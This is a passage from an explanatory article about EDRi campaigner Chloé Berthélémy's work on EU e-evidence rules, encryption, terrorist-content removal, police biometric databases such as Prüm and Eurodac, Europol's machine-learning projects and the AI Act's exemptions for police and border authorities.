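The rules are stricter if the prosecutor wants the emails themselves, or records of whom the owner wrote to. A judge must then approve the order, and the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Irish authorities also receive a copy, and usually have ten days to object, for example because the order threatens press freedom or would clearly breach a fundamental right. But they get no copy if the French authorities have reasonable grounds to believe that the crime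 took place in France and that the account's owner lives there. If the company does not comply, Ireland can enforce the order and fine the company up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

The argument for the system is that it would get data to the police faster. When the Commission proposed it in 2018, it said the existing European procedure could take up to 120 days and requests under older legal-assistance treaties took ten months on average. Some companies delete the data within that time.

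In June 2023, EDRi published an open letter asking Parliament to reject the package. The signatories included associations of doctors, lawyers and journalists, as well as internet providers. They said the package lacked appropriate safeguards and would severely undermine fundamental rights. EDRi lists the letter on its page *Chloé Berthélémy*, but it is a joint statement by all the signatories.

The French example shows why those professions had reason to worry. When an order is only for a name, the company is the only body outside France that sees the order before the data is handed over. The company may not know that the account belongs to a journalist's source or a lawyer's client, and it can raise such a concern based only on what the order says. The Irish authorities might know no more, but they would have no commercial reason to avoid a dispute. For emails and contact records, the exception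 for domestic cases leaves a similar gap, although a French judge will have approved the order.

Parliament approved the package that month. The regulation set 18 August 2026 as the date from which authorities could use it.

### Encrypted messages

An order to hand over messages achieves little if the company cannot read them. WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Police call the resulting loss of evidence "going dark". In 2023 the Commission set up an expert group on access to data, and critics nicknamed it "Going Dark". The group made its recommendations in May 2024 and finished its report that November.

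The Commission took up much of this work in ProtectEU, its internal security strategy of April 2025, and in a June roadmap on access to data. It said that 85% of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence, according to Agence Europe's *Lawful access to data by law enforcement authorities*. It also promised a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, to look for ways to give police lawful access to encrypted data without harming cybersecurity. National leaders backed the general aim of "effective access to data" two days after the June roadmap, eucrim's *Council Assesses Commission's ProtectEU Plan* reports.

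Berthélémy had attacked this agenda a year earlier, before the European elections, in *It's time for a heart-to-heart about the EU's surveillance agenda*, a May 2024 Euronews article written with EDRi communications officer Viktoria Tomova. That March, Russian television had obtained a secret conversation between German air force officers who had used poorly secured software. Berthélémy and Tomova argued that this showed governments need secure communications as much as everyone else. They also criticised a statement by 32 European police chiefs. According to the article, the chiefs wanted technology companies to stop introducing end-to-end encryption and to build "backdoors" into their systems.

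The police chiefs, however, said they supported encryption and rejected the idea that society must choose between privacy and public safety. They wanted companies to design services that could still give police a suspect's messages when the law allowed it. The difficulty, which Berthélémy had raised in 2018, is that any such opening is also a security hole. The German leak shows the harm that weak security can do, but no police backdoor caused it, so it supports only part of the argument.

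Most of the article was about how the Commission makes policy. Its home affairs department, DG HOME, had drafted a law on child sexual abuse material that could require companies to scan private messages. Berthélémy and Tomova wrote that the department had met repeatedly with large technology companies and with Thorn, an American organisation that sells scanning tools, while refusing to meet digital-rights groups. They accused Commissioner Johansson of misleading the public by saying she had consulted such groups. They also cited a journalistic investigation that found Europol had sought unrestricted access to the data scanning would produce.

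They called for stricter lobbying rules, a formal place for civil society in lawmaking, and a new home affairs commissioner who understood human rights. These complaints came from one of the groups that felt excluded, but the meetings with companies are facts that others can check. An unbalanced consultation is a good reason to distrust a proposal, but it does not settle whether scanning would protect children.

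Berthélémy returned to the subject on 29 December 2025 in *The Last of Us*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress with Svea Windwehr, a policy adviser at Mozilla and co-chair of D64, a German digital-policy association. In their abstract, they described ProtectEU as an "attack" on encryption that would also bring back mandatory data retention and strengthen Europol and Frontex. They pointed out that the Commission was loosening environmental and consumer protection rules while asking for more regulation on security. They planned to explain where campaigners could put pressure on EU lawmaking, and called for new alliances.

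ProtectEU contained a promise to look for technical solutions but did not require companies to weaken encryption, so "attack" was a forecast of where the policy would lead. Campaigners have reason to object early, because the choice of technical options will shape any later law.

In July 2026 Johansson's successor, Magnus Brunner, wanted to go further. Asked about surveillance of messaging services, he said that "perhaps we are a bit too slow there" (Prock 2026, *Brunner zu Messenger-Überwachung*). A dispute over scanning for child abuse material also continued. In March, Parliament rejected an extension of temporary rules that let companies scan messages voluntarily, but the Council later adopted one lasting until 2028 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council adopted regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection*).

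Spyware also lets governments get around encryption by infecting a phone and reading messages on the device. EDRi's page *Chloé Berthélémy* lists two articles on spyware. One is a complaint that the EU's approach had not changed three weeks after reports of spyware attacks on members of Parliament's defence committee in February 2024. The other is a call for Parliament to protect journalists from government spying. Also that month, Berthélémy asked Parliament for the Commission's reply to Parliament's spyware inquiry. Officials told her it was already on Parliament's website, where she had been unable to find it.

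### Removing terrorist content

The EU's Terrorist Content Online Regulation has applied since June 2022. It lets a designated authority in any EU country order a company that hosts users' content to remove terrorist material, or block it across the EU, within one hour. The authority, which does not have to be a court, must normally give a company 12 hours' notice before its first order. A company that persistently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

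If the company is based in another country, the authorities there receive a copy of the removal order. They have 72 hours to check whether it seriously or manifestly violates the regulation or fundamental rights, and can cancel it if so. The company or the person who posted the material can also ask for this check. But a wrongly removed post may already have been offline for three days, which matters if it concerned a protest or an election.

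The Commission chose the one-hour limit because terrorist material spreads fastest, and does most harm, soon after someone posts it. In 2021, EDRi and dozens of other organisations asked Parliament to reject the law. They feared it would push companies towards automated filters, and objected that authorities could order removals without a judge's approval. The final text exempts material published for journalism, education, art or research, but a filter may not distinguish a propaganda video from a news report that shows part of it.

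Removal orders address one of EDRi's complaints about Europol's referrals, because an order is based on a legal definition of terrorist content rather than a company's terms of service. The recipient can also challenge an order in court. But referrals have continued alongside the orders, and Europol's PERCI platform handles both, which helps explain why Berthélémy asked for the EDPS's opinion on PERCI.

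She has also tried to find out how governments use the regulation. Each year they must tell the Commission how many removal orders they issued, how much material companies removed, and how many complaints users made. According to AsktheEU's *Chloé Berthélémy*, she has requested these national reports three times. The Commission granted her first request in part in June 2023 and her second in full in July 2024. It acknowledged the third on 17 December 2025, which was still open a month later.

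## Artificial intelligence and biometric data in policing and border control

Police and border authorities across the EU exchange fingerprints and facial images, and they increasingly use AI to search the data they collect. Berthélémy's main objection is that police databases reflect whom officers choose to stop and investigate, so software that relies on these databases may repeat the officers' prejudices.

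She has made this argument about Europol and shared databases. She does not appear to have published anything under her own name on the AI Act's exemptions for police, border authorities and security services. None of the articles EDRi lists under her name is about the Act, which her colleagues cover.

### Facial images in police databases

On 22 September 2020, LIBE held a hearing on a plan to let police forces search each other's facial images, according to Statewatch's *MEPs raise concerns on EU plans for police facial recognition database*. The plan would extend the Prüm rules, which already covered DNA, fingerprints and vehicle registrations. In a DNA or fingerprint search under those rules, the system first shows an officer whether another country has a match, without giving a name. The officer then asks that country for the person's details.

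Berthélémy told the committee that European policing and justice suffer from systemic racial bias. According to Biometric Update's *EU police face biometrics system debated by lawmakers*, she said the system should not go into operation because false matches were likely. Niovi Vavoula, a legal scholar, also warned that false matches would particularly affect ethnic minorities. Tomas Tobé, a member of Parliament, said police had to share information to fight crime effectively, but he wanted to know how much facial recognition helps investigations.

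In March 2021 Berthélémy submitted EDRi's answers to a European Commission consultation on the Prüm rules. EDRi said in *Public consultation on strengthening the automated data exchange under the Prüm framework* (2021) that connecting national databases exposes minorities and migrants, whom police already over-record, to more surveillance. It also objected that the rules allowed a DNA match on only six points of a profile, which makes chance matches more likely in a large database. A 2018 study for the European Parliament had found cases in which police arrested or investigated innocent people after a match.

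EDRi added that, in the few studies available, fewer than 10% of matches were used as evidence or in criminal proceedings. That figure is an incomplete measure of the matches' usefulness, because a match can open a line of inquiry or rule out a suspect without reaching court. But EDRi was right to ask for the numbers, because the Commission was crediting the system with solving many crimes.

European Digital Rights "strongly" opposed adding facial images to the Prüm system for sharing police data (EDRi, 2020) and wanted a public debate on facial recognition first. The EU added them anyway in the Prüm II regulation of 2024.

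### Eurodac

Eurodac has stored asylum seekers' fingerprints since 2003. It was originally created to help governments work out which country should handle an asylum claim. If someone applies in Germany and the database shows that Italy took their fingerprints first, Germany can ask Italy to take responsibility. The 2024 reform made the database much larger.

| | Before the reform | After the reform |
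|---|---|---|
| Biometric data | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and facial images |
| Minimum age | 14 | 6 |
| People caught crossing the border irregularly | Data kept for 18 months | Data kept for five years |
| People found living in the EU irregularly | Data compared but not kept | Data kept for five years |

The new rules also cover people rescued at sea and refugees whom EU countries resettle from abroad.

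The full title of the European Parliament and Council's *Règlement (UE) 2024/1358* (2024) lists its official purposes, including applying the asylum rules, identifying people who are in the EU irregularly, and answering search requests from police and Europol. Biometric Update reported that supporters said the reform would help criminal and terrorism investigations and migration management. Facial images would let officials identify people whose fingerprints are unusable. The Commission also argued that registering younger children would help trace those who go missing or lose their families.

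Days before Parliament's vote in April 2024, Berthélémy and Laurence Meyer of the Digital Freedom Fund, an EDRi member, criticised the reform in EDRi's *The colonial biometric legacy at heart of new EU asylum system*, first published in EUobserver. They traced biometric identification to the slave trade, police records in French colonies and British fingerprinting in India. They argued that Eurodac continues this history because it uses people's bodies to control where they can go.

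The history explains why many people distrust such databases, but not whether this one is justified. Berthélémy and Meyer's argument about present-day effects is more useful for that. Some asylum seekers burn or cut their fingertips because identification can lead to detention or return to a country with dreadful reception conditions. Policymakers treated the injuries as a reason to collect facial images as well. Berthélémy and Meyer thought policymakers should have seen the injuries as a sign that the asylum rules were inhumane.

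They also rejected the claim that the reform was a technicality, and specialists support them on this. Vavoula (2024), who had spoken at the 2020 hearing, titled her paper *The Transformation of Eurodac from an Asylum Tool into an Immigration Database*. EPC (2025), a Brussels think tank, expected Eurodac to become the "operational backbone" of EU migration management.

Two of their other points are weaker. They compared the registration of six-year-olds with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which, they said, children under 16 cannot consent to the use of their data. That age limit concerns online services, and countries can lower it to 13. Border authorities do not rely on anyone's consent. Berthélémy and Meyer also wrote that police could search Eurodac "without having to meet almost any conditions". The reform makes searches easier, but police must still be investigating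 terrorism or another serious crime and have reasonable grounds to think the search will help in that case.

### Europol's machine-learning projects

Berthélémy's most direct statement on AI is *How Europol's reform enables 'NSA-style' surveillance operations* (2021), an article about the reform that became law the following year. French and Dutch police had collected more than 100 million messages from the encrypted phone service EncroChat. That is too many to read, so police use data mining, which searches for patterns, to find suspects they did not know about. Berthélémy argued that this could destroy the presumption of innocence, because police examine everyone's messages before suspecting anyone in particular. The software also has to give some characteristics more weight than others, and she warned that racial prejudice can influence that choice, but she gave no example of a Europol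 analysis that had discriminated against anyone.

Europol was already working on such software. By late 2020 it planned to train seven machine-learning models to flag suspicious EncroChat conversations, according to Solomon's *Europol AI*. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* reports that Europol wanted to run the models once over the whole dataset, so that analysts would have fewer messages to check. Europol resisted a review by the EDPS, arguing that machine learning was not a new type of processing with specific risks for people's rights. The EDPS opened a review anyway, and Europol paused the work.

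In September 2021 ten EDPS inspectors visited Europol's headquarters in The Hague. They found almost no documents about monitoring the models' training that were written at the time. Europol had written all the development documents it gave the EDPS after work on the models stopped. It had not considered the risk of bias or statistical errors, although its analysts thought there was little chance of the models wrongly implicating anyone. Europol had issued a policy, *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021), only that June. It never used the seven models in investigations, because it had no legal power to do so before the 2022 reform.

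### EDRi's 2021 recommendations

Three months before the inspection, EDRi warned in its *Recommendations on the revision of Europol's mandate* (2021) that Europol could not judge its own AI projects impartially. The paper credits two member organisations, IT-Pol Denmark and Statewatch, but names no individual author. EDRi credits Berthélémy with the article that announced it the same day, *Europol inches closer to increasing its powers despite lacking accountability* (2021), and she may well have worked on the recommendations too.

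The Commission wanted Europol to train algorithms on real police data, but proposed barring it from using a research project to make decisions about the people whose data went into it. EDRi spotted a gap in this protection. If Europol trained a model on the records of young men from one neighbourhood, it could not act against them on the basis of the project. But police could later use the finished model on those same men or their neighbours, and the model might have learned to treat the neighbourhood itself as suspicious.

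The Commission also argued that tools made in Europe, under European rules, would be less biased than imported ones. EDRi called this a red herring, arguing that European police forces also discriminate and that their records would shape the tools' results. It considered technical methods for removing prejudice from data or a model's output ("de-biasing") immature, and doubted that anyone could find a reliable standard for measuring bias in files on millions of people, mostly supplied by the police.

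EDRi wanted lawmakers to remove Europol's power to train algorithms. If they kept it, EDRi asked for published human rights impact assessments throughout each project, and for a group of European and national parliamentarians to have the power to stop a project.

The inspection confirmed EDRi's doubts about leaving Europol to assess itself. It did not test the claim about de-biasing, because Europol had not considered bias at all. EDRi had good reason to say that a technical correction cannot make up for discriminatory policing, but such corrections can still be useful. For instance, more varied training images can improve a model that recognises white faces better than black ones.

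### The tools Europol uses now

In October 2023 Europol introduced EU Cares, which handles reports of child sexual abuse material from an American clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The system downloads the reports, checks them against Europol's data and sends them to national police almost immediately. It had delivered 780,000 reports by January 2025.

Computer Weekly reports that Europol had identified a risk of wrongly naming someone as an owner or distributor of abuse material. The EDPS found that Europol had not fully assessed the risks of automating the work, and warned of "severe consequences" if data were wrong. Europol promised to label doubtful data as "unconfirmed" and to improve how it removes reports that the American centre withdraws.

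German federal police, who receive the centre's reports directly, found that 48.3% of the 205,728 reports they got in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. The figure shows how much unreliable material an automated system could spread if nobody checks it, but it does not measure errors by EU Cares, because those reports never passed through it.

In October 2024 Europol also signed a contract for NeoFace Watch, a facial recognition system from the Japanese company NEC. Specialists on child sexual exploitation use it. The EDPS had warned that it might be less accurate on minors, so Europol excluded children under 12. In tests by an American government institute, an NEC algorithm failed to identify people in up to 38% of cases when the photographs were poorly lit. NEC answered that its product came first in the institute's latest round, and that a British laboratory had found no false matches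 in typical live use. Good test results do not guarantee good results on Europol's images, which may come from the internet or security cameras.

Europol said that the EDPS supervises its use of personal data closely and that human experts check the output of AI tools before anyone uses it. Europol refuses to publish its data protection assessments, saying they could help criminals. Its Fundamental Rights Officer has acknowledged in several reports that no tools yet exist for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights.

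### Exemptions in the AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and puts duties on others that it classes as high-risk, including many in policing and migration. It treats the authorities in these fields more leniently in four main ways:

- **National security.** The Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- **Exceptions to the bans.** Police may use live facial recognition in public to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. They need a national law that allows it and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The ban on software that infers emotions covers only workplaces and schools, so it does not reach police interviews or border checks.
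- **Secret registration.** Police, migration and border authorities register high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.
- **More time for EU databases.** The 2024 text gives AI components of large EU databases, including Eurodac, until the end of 2030 to comply if they enter service before August 2027.

Most duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but that year Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them. The new date for police and migration systems is 2 December 2027.

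Suppose that, after that date, a police force buys a system to compare security camera images with its stored photographs of suspects. Suppose also that a city transport authority buys the same system to recognise people it has banned from its stations, and that data protection law allows this, which is far from certain. Under the 2024 text, their duties would differ as follows.

| Duty | Police force | Transport authority |
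|---|---|---|
| Assess the effects on people's rights before first use | Yes | Yes |
| Have two people confirm a match before acting on it | Yes, unless EU or national law calls this disproportionate | Yes |
| Register the use | In the non-public section, without a summary of the rights assessment | In the public section, with a summary |
| Tell people that the system helps make decisions about them | Under police data protection rules, which allow delays and exceptions | Yes |
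| Get approval to search for a particular suspect | Yes, within 48 hours at the latest, but not to identify an unknown suspect for the first time | Does not arise |

The police therefore still have duties under the Act, including one that the transport authority lacks. The main difference is that outsiders such as journalists could look up the transport authority's system, but only regulators could look up the police force's. If an intelligence service bought the same software purely for national security, the Act would impose none of these duties.

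### The arguments over the exemptions

Governments argued that national security is their own responsibility under the EU treaties, and that criminals could learn from a public list of police tools. In France's Assemblée nationale, one speaker said security services needed room to use AI, with judges' approval to protect fundamental rights. According to Computer Weekly, Europol officials pressed the Commission in 2022 to ensure police could use AI in investigations and to avoid limits in the Act. Internal documents in Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* show that France and other countries successfully lobbied for looser rules on police and border authorities.

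In Amnesty International's joint appeal *EU policymakers*, civil society groups sought to limit police use of AI to what the rule of law allows, rather than prevent it altogether. In December 2023, 70 organisations and 34 experts urged the AI Act's negotiators not to "trade away our rights". EDRi later said that the final Act contained some protections but fell short of its potential. In *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality* (2025), Sarah Chander and Caterina Rodelli of Protect Not Surveil likewise called the protection the Act had promised imperfect and incomplete.

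The case for secrecy is persuasive for a live operation, where publicity could warn a suspect. It is much weaker for the fact that a police force owns a facial recognition system, because knowing this rarely helps anyone escape it. Regulators can still inspect such systems, as the EDPS did at Europol in 2021. But the public learned of the findings because journalists obtained the documents, and journalists have little idea what to ask for when a system is listed in a secret register.
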